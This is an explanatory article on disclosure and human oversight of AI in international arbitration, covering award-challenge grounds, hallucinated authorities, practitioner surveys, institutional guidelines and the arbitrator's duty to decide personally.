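# Disclosure and Human Oversight of AI in Arbitration

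## Arbitration and the tasks AI performs in it

Arbitration is a private process in which parties agree to have one or more arbitrators make a binding decision on their dispute. Companies often choose it for cross-border contracts because neither side then has to sue in the other's home courts. The arbitrator or panel deciding a case is called the tribunal, and its binding decision, normally with written reasons, is called the award. Arbitrators, lawyers and the institutions that administer cases now use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe, research, summarise, calculate and draft. They disagree about what users of AI must tell the other participants and what a human must do for the decision to count as the arbitrator's own.

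### From the agreement to the award

Three legal texts govern much of what follows. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, obliges courts in its member states to respect arbitration agreements and enforce foreign awards. The Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration is a template statute that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 1985 and amended in 2006; many countries have enacted it. The United States has the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2024).

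An arbitration begins with an agreement, usually a clause in a contract that the parties signed before any dispute arose. If one party goes to court anyway, Article II of the Convention requires the court to send the case to arbitration when the other party asks, unless the clause is void, inoperative or impossible to perform.

The parties then choose who will decide. They may want an engineer for a construction case, or a lawyer who knows the governing law. Under section 5 of the American statute, the court follows the appointment method the parties agreed on, and appoints an arbitrator itself only if they agreed on no method or the method failed. Litigants in court cannot choose their judge, which is one reason arbitration users care so much whether the person they picked did the work.

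The tribunal runs the case through procedural orders, its written directions on timing, evidence and hearings. Article 18 of the Model Law entitles each party to equal treatment and a full opportunity to present its case. Article 24 gives either party a hearing on request, unless both have agreed to proceed on documents alone. It also entitles both parties to see any expert report or evidentiary document on which the tribunal may rely. A tribunal secretary, an assistant with no power to decide, may organise the file and sometimes draft text.

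Under Articles 29 and 31, a majority of the tribunal can decide, and the award must be in writing, be signed, and give reasons unless the parties waive them. The reasons matter particularly to the losing party because they are normally its only evidence of how the tribunal treated its arguments.

Arbitrations are usually confidential, though the source of the duty varies. In England it comes from the common law, and Hill Dickinson's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026* notes that the reformers who revised the Arbitration Act in 2025 decided against adding a general duty to the statute. A lawyer or arbitrator who pastes a witness statement into a public AI chatbot may breach that duty.

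Parties normally cannot appeal an arbitral award on the merits. The UNCITRAL secretariat explains in its note on the Model Law that parties who agree to arbitrate consciously exclude the courts because they prefer a fast and final result. Parties can agree to have a second arbitral tribunal hear appeals, as some commodity trades do, but few other contracts provide for one.

### The grounds for refusing or cancelling an award

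A losing party can still turn to the courts in two ways. It can ask a court in the country where the tribunal made the award to set it aside, which means cancelling the award without rehearing the merits. The Model Law allows three months for this. Or it can wait until the winner seeks enforcement against its assets, perhaps in another country, and resist there. Article V of the New York Convention lets a court refuse enforcement only on these grounds:

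- A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid.
- The losing party had no proper notice or could not present its case.
- The award decides matters that the parties never submitted to arbitration.
- The tribunal's composition or procedure departed from the parties' agreement or, where they agreed nothing, from the law of the place of arbitration.
- The award is not yet binding, or a court where the tribunal made it has set it aside or suspended it.
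- The enforcing country's law does not allow arbitration of that subject.
- Enforcement would offend the enforcing country's public policy.

The party resisting enforcement must prove any of the first five, while a court can raise the last two on its own initiative. Article 34 of the Model Law makes the same grounds, apart from the fifth, the only reasons for setting an award aside. Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act has a shorter list, and an American court may vacate (that is, set aside) an award where:

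- a party obtained it by corruption, fraud or undue means;
- an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt;
- the arbitrators refused a justified postponement, refused to hear material evidence or otherwise misbehaved in a way that harmed a party's rights;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so imperfectly that no final and definite award resulted.

None of the three lists includes an ordinary mistake of fact or law, and none mentions AI. So if an arbitrator adopts a chatbot's misreading of a contract, the misreading alone gives the losing party no ground to challenge the award. That party has to fit its complaint under one of the listed grounds, for example by arguing that the procedure was not the one it agreed to.

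Arithmetic errors are easier to correct. Article 33 of the Model Law lets a party ask the tribunal, within thirty days, to correct an error in computation, and section 11 of the US Federal Arbitration Act lets a court correct an evident material miscalculation.

### Generative AI and hallucination

The term "AI" covers very different kinds of software and has no generally accepted definition. A Mondaq chapter on arbitrating intellectual-property disputes lists several. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a body for technology disputes, defines AI as computer systems that perform tasks commonly associated with human cognition. The European Union's AI Act defines it as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Read literally, either definition could include a good search engine, so a rule that attaches duties to "any use of AI" may apply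 much more widely than its drafter intended.

For arbitration, the more useful distinction is between tools that sort existing material and tools that write. Arbitrators accepted one kind of sorting tool, predictive coding, years ago. The software learns from a lawyer's sample decisions which documents in a large collection are likely to be relevant. It can miss a document but, unlike a tool that writes, cannot invent one.

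Generative AI can invent legal authorities. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and builds an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece for how well it fits what came before. Nothing in that process checks whether the answer is true, so a request for a supporting precedent can produce plausible party names, a year and a court for a case that does not exist. Such plausible but false output is called a hallucination. Connecting the model to a legal database reduces the problem, but the model may still misdescribe a real judgment, which is harder to spot because the citation is correct. Courts now see such errors regularly. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* collects cases in which an English court referred lawyers to their regulators over invented authorities and a Singapore court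 imposed personal costs orders. Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. India's Supreme Court treated a trial court's reliance on AI-generated judgments as misconduct, and in 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award whose reasoning rested on hallucinated authorities.

### The tasks, from clerical to decisive

The list below runs roughly in order of how far an error, or a quiet choice by the software, could change who wins.

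1. Timetables and correspondence: proposing dates, tracking time and costs, drafting routine letters.
2. Transcription of hearings.
3. Translation of documents and interpretation of testimony.
4. Legal research.
5. Document review: finding the relevant items in a large collection.
6. Summaries of submissions and evidence, including chronologies and lists of issues.
7. Damages arithmetic: interest, currency conversion, the present value of lost profits.
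8. Procedural history and the factual narrative of the award.
9. Assessment of evidence: which witness to believe, which document carries more weight.
10. Drafting of the reasons that lead to the result.

*The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence*, a Wolters Kluwer blog essay on the 2026 rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), groups AI tasks in arbitration into three tiers. Search, transcription, translation and checking citations against a real database are mechanical. Summaries, chronologies and legal memoranda are "generative-assistive", because the system composes statements that could end up in the award. Weighing evidence and generating reasons are decisional. The essay bases these tiers on the ICC's provisions on tribunal secretaries, who may research law, check references and draft the factual parts of an award under the tribunal's review. The ICC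 wrote those provisions for people, and applying them to AI is the essay's own argument.

The tiers are a good first sort, but several tasks can fall into more than one. The essay classes translation as mechanical, yet a translator composes new sentences, and the outcome of a contract dispute may depend on how one word is translated. In research, retrieving every judgment that cites a given article is a search, while picking the ones that matter is already part of the legal analysis. According to the same essay, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI also make this distinction, classing the selection of precedents as high-risk but not retrieval-only search.

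Damages show the problem most plainly. Suppose a claimant lost profits of 1 million a year for five years. Discounted at 8 per cent a year, those profits are worth about 3.99 million at the start of the period; at 12 per cent, they are worth about 3.60 million. Any spreadsheet can do this calculation correctly, but the choice of rate, which the parties' experts will dispute, changes the result by nearly 390,000. A tool that fills in a rate because nobody specified one is deciding a disputed issue as well as calculating.

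Summaries are in the middle of the list, but they could arguably go lower, near the tasks that decide the case. If a summary leaves out a defence, an arbitrator who reads only the summary will not consider it. Procedural history seems even more routine, but an award that omits an objection a party raised in time may give that party an argument in court.

### Who uses AI

Parties and their lawyers are the obvious users of AI in arbitration. Pinsent Masons describes the attraction as faster research and drafting and less friction in document-heavy cases. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Setting Standards* (2025) quotes a Queen Mary University of London survey in which 90 per cent of respondents expected to use AI for research, data analytics and document review. Because the figure is for expected use, it gives little indication of how much they were already using it.

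Witnesses also use AI. Concern about expert witnesses is well established, but the Mondaq chapter notes that fact witnesses have received less attention. If a witness asks a chatbot to explain the issues in the case, the explanation may shape what they remember at the hearing.

Arbitral institutions use AI in their own administration. At a 2026 conference in Astana, Ziping Wei of the China International Economic and Trade Arbitration Commission (CIETAC) said that CIETAC uses AI for English–Chinese interpretation and transcription, and to find arbitrators in its database who match parties' requirements (SCC Online, *Trust, but verify*, 2026). CIETAC is also building tools to extract arguments from submissions, separate disputed from undisputed issues and generate the procedural and factual sections of awards. Christopher Campbell-Holt, registrar of the court and arbitration centre in Astana,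 put the accuracy of the conference's live English–Russian transcription at about 90 to 95 per cent. If that figure counts words, an hour of ordinary speech (some 9,000 words) would contain 450 to 900 wrong words, which is tolerable for following a panel discussion but much less so for a cross-examination.

Freshfields notes that the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre (HKIAC) offers AI summaries of its procedural decisions. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has gone furthest, with an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. In Wolters Kluwer's earlier *Are Arbitral Institutions Using Artificial Intelligence*, the institutions that were still only considering AI were mostly interested in clerical work such as casework reports and draft letters.

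Arbitrators' own use of AI is the hardest to measure because much of it happens in private. Filip Nordlund of Legora, which sells AI tools to lawyers, told the Astana panel that some barristers and arbitrators already use software to summarise submissions before they consider a matter. He has a commercial interest in the trend, but the claim is plausible. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says arbitrators could use AI for summaries, chronologies, research and even drafting parts of an award, and compares the tool to a cheap tribunal secretary.

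### Guidelines and soft law

Most written standards for these uses are soft law, meaning guidelines that bind only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them. According to Mondaq's *Setting Standards*, parties can adopt the guideline of the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) in the arbitration clause or a separate agreement, and a tribunal can adopt it in a procedural order. Unadopted guidelines may still matter because they can become evidence of good practice over time.

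The earliest of the main texts on AI in arbitration is SVAMC's (2024), which a survey by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls the first arbitration guidelines specific to AI. The most detailed is CIArb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025), which comes with a template agreement and a template procedural order.

| Issuer | Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) | Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in International Arbitration | 30 April 2024 | Soft law; applies if the parties agree, the tribunal orders it or an institution adopts it |
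| Stockholm Chamber of Commerce Arbitration Institute (SCC) | Guide to the use of artificial intelligence in cases administered under the SCC rules | October 2024 | Flexible guidance with no specific obligations |
| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) | Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration | March 2025, updated September 2025 | Soft law; binds only on adoption |
| AAA and its International Centre for Dispute Resolution (AAA-ICDR) | Guidance on arbitrators' use of AI tools | March 2025 | Institutional guidance, worded partly as requirements |
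| Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC) | Note on the use of AI in arbitration proceedings | April 2025 | Guidance to help participants discuss AI use |

All five reject handing the decision to a machine, but they differ on when anyone must disclose AI use. CIETAC's provisional guidelines are harder to classify because they are not part of its arbitration rules, yet the Mondaq chapter notes that they use "shall" and read much like rules.

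As of September 2026, the binding rules of the ICC, the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) and UNCITRAL still had no express provision on AI, according to a Mondaq (2026) article on institutional frameworks. The ICC did not add one when it revised its rules, which took effect on 1 June 2026. By contrast, the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board's 2026 international rules encourage early discussion of AI in a case. The American provider JAMS issued AI rules in 2024, but as their title indicates, they apply to disputes about AI systems, regardless of the tools the arbitrator uses.

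Where the rules contain nothing on AI, the tribunal relies on its general powers. Article 19 of the Model Law lets it conduct the case as it considers appropriate unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and Article 20 of the ICC rules is similar. More guidance is coming. The ICC has set up a task force on AI in dispute resolution, and Alexandre Vagenheim of the legal research company Jus Mundi told the Astana panel that he belongs to a 30-member group, under the LCIA's president, that is drafting guidelines for the International Bar Association on disclosure at each stage of a case.

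## Why the debate moved from permitting AI to setting conditions

The main guidelines on AI in arbitration allow its use with conditions, and many practitioners now describe the whole debate as one about conditions. In *A Human in the Loop*, Heep, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) expect the future of AI in arbitration to depend less on whether people use it than on how firmly human judgment stays in control at each stage. The specialists who spoke to Simson (2026) for *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* took widespread use for granted and discussed new arbitral rules and a rise in challenges to awards.

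The evidence mostly supports this view for research, document review and summaries. But in a survey of more than 2,400 people, most respondents thought arbitrators should not use AI to draft the reasons for an award, and some arbitrators and lawyers still argue the same.

### Who answered the Queen Mary survey

Most of the figures in circulation come from the *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), by the School of International Arbitration at Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case. Between 8 October and 21 December 2024, 2,402 people completed an online questionnaire. The researchers also interviewed 117 people, most of whom had agreed to this in the questionnaire.

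Anyone interested in arbitration could answer the survey, so the percentages may not match the profession as a whole. Lawyers in private practice made up 35 per cent of respondents, full-time arbitrators 17 per cent, and people who split their time equally between the two roles 14 per cent. In-house lawyers, who represent the companies and governments that pay for arbitrations, made up only 10 per cent. Some 27 per cent of respondents had taken part in no more than two arbitrations in the previous five years.

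Asia-Pacific accounted for 47 per cent of the pool and Europe for 21 per cent. (The researchers give these as shares of respondents, but they are probably shares of selections, because people could name several regions and the six regional figures add up to exactly 100.) Of the respondents based in Asia-Pacific, 55 per cent expected AI to make arbitration faster over the next five years, against 30 per cent of those based in Europe, so a pool with more Europeans would probably have been less optimistic about speed.

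### How much use has grown

In the 2018 edition of the survey, 68 per cent of respondents said they never or rarely used AI, although 78 per cent thought arbitration should use more of it. In 2021, 59 per cent said they never or rarely used it. For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked about six tasks separately.

| Task | Used AI for it in the past five years | Expect to in the next five |
|---|---|---|
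| Factual and legal research | 64% | 91% |
| Document review | 59% | 90% |
| Data analytics | 56% | 91% |
| Drafting correspondence | 41% | 75% |
| Evaluating legal arguments | 29% | 69% |
| Drafting submissions | 28% | 66% |

Use has clearly grown, but the growth since 2021 is hard to measure because the question changed. The earlier figures combined "never" and "rarely". In 2025 the options were "never", "sometimes", "often" and "almost always", so someone who had tried an AI research tool twice in five years had to choose between "never" and "sometimes". The 64 per cent of respondents who had used AI for research comprised 46 per cent who chose "sometimes", 14 per cent who chose "often" and 4 per cent who chose "almost always", so fewer than one in five were regular users. The meaning of "AI" had also changed, since the chatbots most people now think of did not exist in 2018.

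The 64 per cent figure is often cited in a stronger form. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Artificial Intelligence In The Hearing Room* (2026) presents it as the share of practitioners who already use AI for research. But the respondents also included academics and the staff of arbitral institutions, and some may have tried such a tool once and given it up.

The table's six tasks also do not include drafting awards or procedural orders, the uses that matter most for the validity of an award. These figures therefore do not show how many arbitrators use AI when they decide cases.

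### What respondents would let arbitrators do

The researchers asked respondents whether they found it appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to assist with each of five tasks, but did not ask about arbitrators' actual use of it.

| Task | Appropriate | Not appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating damages, costs and interest | 77% | 23% |
| Summarising submissions or evidence | 66% | 34% |
| Drafting procedural orders and procedural parts of awards | 60% | 40% |
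| Assessing the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence | 31% | 69% |
| Drafting the reasoning of awards and decisions | 23% | 77% |

In each case the researchers told respondents to assume that the tribunal would oversee the process and review the output, so a respondent who worried only about unchecked AI text had no reason to object. More than three-quarters still objected to the task in the last row. Opposition was higher among arbitrators (80 per cent) and counsel (85 per cent). For this task, then, people in the field had not moved from asking whether to permit AI to asking under what conditions.

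The figures do not include people's reasons for objecting, which affect whether better safeguards could win them over. Some interviewees thought that reasoning must remain the arbitrator's responsibility, an objection that more review would not answer. Others said nobody can reliably establish the rationale behind text that a language model has produced. Evidence that review works could in principle settle that objection. The yes-or-no format also does not distinguish between an arbitrator who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph and one who asks it to write the analysis, since both could count as help with drafting.

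The approval figures also call for caution. Supporters of using AI to calculate damages saw the task as mainly mathematical, but every damages expert interviewed had profound reservations, because an AI tool may not show the method or assumptions behind its number. Those assumptions can be what the parties dispute, as the discount-rate example in the previous section showed. One interviewee objected to AI summaries on the ground that summarising the facts is part of reaching a decision. Support for AI doing procedural drafting was also lower than support for human assistants doing the same work ten years earlier. In 2015, 75 per cent of respondents thought tribunal secretaries could properly draft procedural orders and the non-substantive parts of awards.

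A smaller, earlier survey by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner also found respondents much more willing to accept AI help with the facts than with the law. According to Law360's *Most Lawyers Keen To Limit AI Use In Arbitration*, 73 per cent of its 221 respondents were happy to have AI help with factual summaries, while more than half objected to some uses in legal drafting. Two-thirds wanted more transparency about AI.

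The Queen Mary questionnaire closed in December 2024, before CIArb issued its guideline, before the AAA launched its AI arbitrator and before the Quebec court annulled an award over invented authorities. These events may have shifted opinions in either direction.

### What other usage data show

In the same months, a survey of arbitrators alone found far less use. *Generative AI and the National Academy of Arbitrators* (Katz and Gough, 2025) surveyed members of the academy, who mostly decide workplace disputes. Of 219 respondents, 87 per cent had never used generative AI in their work as arbitrators or mediators. When asked about specific tools instead, 83 per cent reported no use, which suggests that some people do not think of the software they use as generative AI.

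The few arbitrators who did use generative AI mostly searched documents (46 per cent of users) or summarised briefs and case law (33 per cent). Only 4 per cent of users had drafted decisions with it, which was probably one arbitrator, since the percentages fit a group of 24 people. When asked for their first reaction to using generative AI in their practice, 28 per cent of those who answered rejected the idea outright, while 25 per cent were open to it, usually with conditions.

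These arbitrators are not typical of international commercial arbitration. Cameron (2026), who belonged to the academy's study group on AI, puts the average age of members at well over 70 in *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*. He also polled 15 arbitrators in Southern California. Twelve did not use AI in their work as arbitrators, only one admitted to actively using it to summarise testimony or exhibits, and none admitted to drafting awards with it. An arbitrator who had drafted an award with a chatbot would have good reason not to tell a colleague. Both results still make it plausible that arbitrators adopt AI more slowly than the lawyers who appear before them.

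The newest detailed figures come from Alexander, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *International Dispute Resolution Survey*. They surveyed 276 lawyers and company representatives in 25 countries between January and December 2025, and left out arbitrators because they wanted only users' views. Of those who answered on arbitration, 76 per cent rated generative AI useful or extremely useful. Among respondents who had used it in arbitration, 89 per cent had used drafting and document-generation tools, 35 per cent legal research tools and 14 per cent contract analysis tools. The drafting category includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the 89 per cent may include anything from drafting a covering letter to drafting a full pleading.

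Non-users most often mentioned data privacy and security (54 per cent) and lack of trust in the output (46 per cent). Forty-six per cent said they were open to using generative AI in future. These percentages could come from as few as thirteen people, so they are weak evidence about what holds lawyers back.

None of these surveys measures how often arbitrators in large international cases use AI, though one now under way may. According to CMS's *AI in Arbitration* (2026), the ICC's task force on AI launched it in July 2026 to find out how practitioners, arbitrators and institutions use the technology.

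### Why a general ban became impractical

One reason is that undisclosed use is hard to detect. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, points out that the proof in the Quebec case was false references. An arbitrator who had used the same tool but replaced the invented cases with real ones would have left no such evidence. In the American case *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party had to rely on circumstantial evidence. The arbitrator had issued the award two weeks after the hearing and just before a trip to the Galápagos, he had mentioned using AI for unrelated tasks, and parts of the text looked machine-written. In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether he had used AI.

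Lawyers' use of AI is also hard to spot. Only 4 per cent of the arbitrators Katz and Gough surveyed had knowingly seen an advocate use generative AI in one of their cases. Perhaps few advocates used it, but arbitrators usually see only the finished brief, so they could have missed it.

A ban would also be hard to define, because AI is now part of ordinary research tools. As Alexander and colleagues describe, Wolters Kluwer added AI summaries and conversational search to its Kluwer Arbitration database in November 2025, and in January 2026 the ICC made its dispute resolution library available through an AI tool from Jus Mundi. An arbitrator who promised to use no AI would have to avoid features of the databases where arbitrators look up past awards. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), under CIArb's guideline arbitrators may not regulate a party's private use of AI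 that does not affect the evidence, the outcome or an express duty, provided that the local courts generally allow such use in litigation.

Courts have meanwhile shown that they can punish careless use of AI without banning it. In April 2026 a US appeals court removed a lawyer from a criminal appeal, *United States v. Farris*. His staff had produced first drafts of his briefs with CoCounsel, an AI product on the Westlaw legal research platform, and the briefs he filed contained quotations that appear in no legal authority. The judges, whom Heep and colleagues quote at length, criticised him for not checking the text himself or having another lawyer check it. The duties of competence and candour to the court, which are much older than AI, were enough to address his conduct.

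Users also want arbitration to be faster and cheaper. In July 2026 SCC Online reported Professor Mistelis's view that users keep returning to efficiency, cost and confidentiality as priorities. The first two are reasons to use AI, while confidentiality is a reason to restrict it. Baker McKenzie's *The Future of International Arbitration 2026* (2026) reports the same tension in a survey of 600 senior legal and risk professionals, who ranked technology and data security as a top challenge for arbitration, followed by rising costs and delays. People with both worries are likely to prefer conditions on AI, such as using only secure tools, to a ban or unrestricted use.

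Arbitration is under considerable pressure to cut costs. In the survey by Alexander and colleagues, 86 per cent of respondents called cost important or crucial in choosing arbitration, but only 41 per cent were satisfied with it. In the Queen Mary survey, the most common drivers of AI use were saving time for parties and counsel (54 per cent) and reducing costs (44 per cent), and a quarter of respondents named the fear of falling behind competitors. Asked to choose up to three effects of AI over the next five years, 48 per cent picked faster arbitrations, but only 25 per cent picked cheaper ones. One interviewee predicted a new layer of procedure in which lawyers argue about each other's use of AI.

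Some institutions have a further reason to set conditions, which is that they now offer AI products themselves. The AAA, which also has an AI arbitrator, announced a "Resolution Simulator" in March 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), it will give parties a non-binding assessment of the likely outcome before they file a case. An institution that offers such services can hardly tell its arbitrators to avoid AI, and it has a commercial interest in standards that its own products can meet.

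Other institutions are moving towards setting conditions on AI use. A task force member announced that the ICC will soon publish a framework that allows AI tools and keeps the decision with the arbitrator (Bolado, 2026, *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority*). According to Mondaq, the LCIA has made AI a theme of its current rules revision and expects to release a draft for comment in late 2026.

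Mondaq's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence For Its View On Legal Issues?*, published in September 2026, finds no generally applicable rule in international arbitration that stops an arbitrator from asking an AI system legal questions. Existing guidance instead restricts what the arbitrator may do with the answer.

### The case for keeping AI out of the reasons

Those pressures explain why a ban on all AI has little support, but they have less force against a narrower rule that arbitrators should write their reasons without it. Blake, who wrote a textbook on Canadian administrative law, recommends this rule in her title. She lists five risks that the Quebec court identified:

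- AI invents things, including references.
- Its programmed logic is too rigid for decisions that call for discretion and human values.
- It may carry biases from its training data or its designers.
- Using it destroys the secrecy of deliberations, because whatever a user enters feeds back into the system for others to use.
- The public may lose confidence in decisions that appear to come from a machine.

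Some of these risks are stronger arguments for a ban than others. An arbitrator can find invented references by looking each one up. The point about secrecy is too broad, since Heep and colleagues recommend private, secure systems for this reason. "Programmed logic" is a poor description of language models, which can answer the same question differently on different days. That variability is a problem for a decision-maker, but a different problem from rigidity. Bias and public trust are harder to deal with, because checking citations addresses neither.

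The judgment is also more permissive than Blake's title suggests. She notes that the court left open whether AI could write insignificant parts of the reasons. Alexander and colleagues add that the court compared reliable AI to a law clerk or research assistant, which is acceptable as long as it does not drive the decision. Blake's rule is best read as sound advice to a cautious arbitrator. Drafting the reasons with AI may save a few days, but if the award then fails in court, the parties may have to start again with a new arbitrator, as the court ordered in Quebec.

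Some arbitrators object to AI drafting less because of errors than because they reason by writing. One respondent to Katz and Gough wrote that "AI writing would rob me of the thought process to reach a conclusion." Writing out an argument can expose flaws that a person reviewing a fluent draft may never notice. A colleague of Cameron also argued that the parties had bargained for the colleague's reasons, not an AI's. Cameron thinks some resistance may be healthy, and cites a count of more than 700 court decisions worldwide about AI-invented content since 2023, about 90 per cent of them from 2025.

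The difficulty of detecting AI use, which supporters of conditions cite against a ban, also counts against conditions unless they require records that someone can later inspect. If nobody can tell whether an arbitrator used AI, nobody can easily tell whether the arbitrator reviewed the output with care. A rule against AI in the reasons is at least easy for an honest arbitrator to understand, whereas a tired arbitrator told to "review the draft properly" may believe they have done so when they have not.

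The narrower rule is also difficult to apply, because it is unclear where the reasons begin. Among the academy members who used generative AI in arbitration, 21 per cent had edited decisions with it and 17 per cent had drafted standard parts of them. A strict ban would cover both uses, although correcting grammar seems harmless and drafting a standard paragraph on the burden of proof almost as harmless. Research is a harder case, because an arbitrator who reads an AI-written memorandum on limitation clauses and then types every word of the award personally has complied with the rule, yet the analysis may still have come from the AI.

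The rule is also a greater burden in small disputes. Parties to a dispute worth tens of millions can easily afford an arbitrator who writes every sentence, but in a small dispute the arbitrator's fee may exceed what a party could hope to recover. The National Law Review article lists access for lower-value disputes as a potential advantage of AI-assisted arbitration. A small contractor with an unpaid invoice might reasonably prefer an AI-drafted award that a human has reviewed to no award at all, provided both sides knew about the AI drafting and agreed to it.

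## What an arbitrator must decide in person

Arbitrators must decide cases themselves, a duty that lawyers call the arbitrator's personal mandate and that is much older than AI. Delegation means letting another person or a tool exercise the arbitrator's judgment. Arbitrators have always had help from textbooks, experts and secretaries, so the rule cannot mean that they must work alone. Which kinds of help go too far depends on the reasons for the rule.

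### The argument for the personal mandate

According to a Mondaq article on delegation to AI, the Quebec court that annulled an award in 2026 derived the ban on delegation from three principles: the parties' freedom to choose their arbitrator, the duty to give reasons, and the confidentiality of deliberations. An older principle about hearings belongs with them. Together they give four premises:

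1. The parties chose this particular person to decide their dispute.
2. Whoever decides a case must have heard it.
3. Writing out the reasons tests a first impression.
4. Deliberations are secret.

An arbitrator may not delegate their judgment to anyone else. Lawyers developed the premises behind this conclusion with human helpers in mind, and not all of those premises apply equally well to software.

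The parties may have chosen an arbitrator for her thirty years of experience with insurance contracts. If a chatbot supplies the analysis, they get it from something neither of them chose. But they also accepted her way of working. An engineer who decides a construction case may run structural calculations on a computer, and we would still say that the engineer decided the case. So the parties' choice determines who must judge the case, but leaves the arbitrator considerable freedom over her tools. This argument is weaker when a court or an institution appointed the arbitrator.

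In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear." Subordinates could collect and analyse the evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider it himself. The case concerned a government department, but its reasoning applies naturally to arbitrators. A language model can process an entire case file in minutes, but the arbitrator must still know the evidence on which the decision rests.

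The premise about writing is also why some arbitrators refuse to let AI draft for them. The law does not rely heavily on that premise, since parties can waive reasons, and on a panel of three the chair often drafts while the others comment. But the law does expect the reasons in the award to be the ones that persuaded the tribunal. AI-drafted reasons can fail to meet that expectation, because a model asked to justify a result will produce a justification whether or not anybody reasoned that way. CIArb also warns that the opacity of many AI tools makes it harder for arbitrators to give "transparent and truthful justifications" for their decisions.

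Secret deliberations let arbitrators speak frankly to each other and change their minds. A secure AI system largely prevents leaks, so the need for secrecy mainly affects which tool arbitrators should use. On a panel, an arbitrator who consults an AI tool also brings in an outside influence that the other two may not know about. CIArb advises arbitrators to consult their co-arbitrators before using one.

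The duty to hear the case is therefore the most demanding of the four. Lawyers generally hold that parties cannot waive in advance their right to present their case under Article 18 of the Model Law. This right means little if the arbitrator never considers what the parties presented.

### The tribunal secretary comparison

Courts have rarely ruled on delegation to AI, but they have often ruled on delegation to tribunal secretaries. In the best-known case, a tribunal ordered Russia in 2014 to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about 50 billion dollars. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, arguing in part that the tribunal's assistant had written much of them. According to Mondaq, the Hague Court of Appeal assumed that the assistant had contributed significantly to the drafting, but found no proof that he had taken part in the decision-making. In the court's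 view, unless the parties had agreed otherwise, the tribunal could choose how much to rely on an assistant for drafting, provided that it made the substantive decisions itself.

In the English case *P v Q* (2017), the chairman of the tribunal wrote an email asking the secretary for a reaction to one party's latest letter, but sent it by mistake to that party's law firm. The party later applied to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing that they had left too much to the chairman and the secretary. Mr Justice Popplewell refused, holding that an arbitrator who asks a secretary for an opinion does not, by that alone, fail to decide personally. He added, however, that the safest practice is to give secretaries no task that could involve expressing a view on the merits.

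Courts in France, Germany, Switzerland and Belgium have also consistently rejected claims of this kind, according to Mondaq. Judges therefore focus on who made the decision and tolerate a lot of help with the text. If they applied the same test to software, an award might well survive a challenge when the arbitrator resolved every issue and then had a chatbot write up the result. But these cases also show how hard it is to prove what happened in private, so a failed challenge does not establish that the arbitrators decided everything themselves. The Dutch court had no evidence comparable to the invented authorities in the Quebec award.

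A secretary and a language model differ in several ways that affect the comparison:

- The parties usually know the secretary's name and can object to a conflict of interest. The secretary promises confidentiality and can later explain what happened. A model cannot take on any duty, and its supplier may replace it with a new version halfway through the case.
- A secretary who sat through the hearing can tell the arbitrator that a planned line of reasoning does not fit the evidence. A model has only the text that somebody gave it.
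- A secretary needs days or weeks for a long draft, and normally starts from the arbitrator's instructions. A model can produce a complete award before the arbitrator has opened the file.
- Secretaries make mistakes, but very few of them invent court decisions.

A model has some advantages over a human secretary. It has no career to advance and no friendship with counsel. It can also leave a better record, because an arbitrator can save every prompt and answer. In the Yukos litigation, Russia had to rely on a linguist's analysis of writing style to argue that the tribunal's assistant had written parts of the awards.

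The comparison with secretaries therefore sets an upper limit on what an arbitrator may delegate to AI. An arbitrator who may not give a task to a trusted secretary surely may not give it to a chatbot, but a task that a secretary may do is not necessarily safe for software.

### Where assistance ends in the guidelines

The five main guidelines differ on the boundary between assistance and delegation. The table's entries for VIAC and the AAA-ICDR are based on Mondaq and Lewis Silkin.

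| Issuer | What stays with the arbitrator | Where assistance ends |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMC (Guideline 6) | Every part of the personal mandate | When the tool replaces the arbitrator's own analysis of the facts, law and evidence |
| CIArb | Decision-making powers and independent judgment | At analysis, research or interpretation that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions" |
| AAA-ICDR | Reasoned judgment and control over the arbitrator's own evaluation | When the tool becomes a substitute rather than a support |
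| VIAC | Full authority over the decision-making process | When the arbitrator gives up that authority |
| SCC | The decision and the reasoning | When the tool goes beyond "support" for decision-making |

Suppose an arbitrator asks an AI tool whether a time limit in the contract bars the claim. The tool finds the relevant cases, applies them to the facts and concludes that the claim is barred. The arbitrator checks the cases, thinks the matter through and agrees. This is probably acceptable under the SVAMC and AAA-ICDR texts because she did her own analysis. VIAC's wording also seems to permit it, since she kept control.

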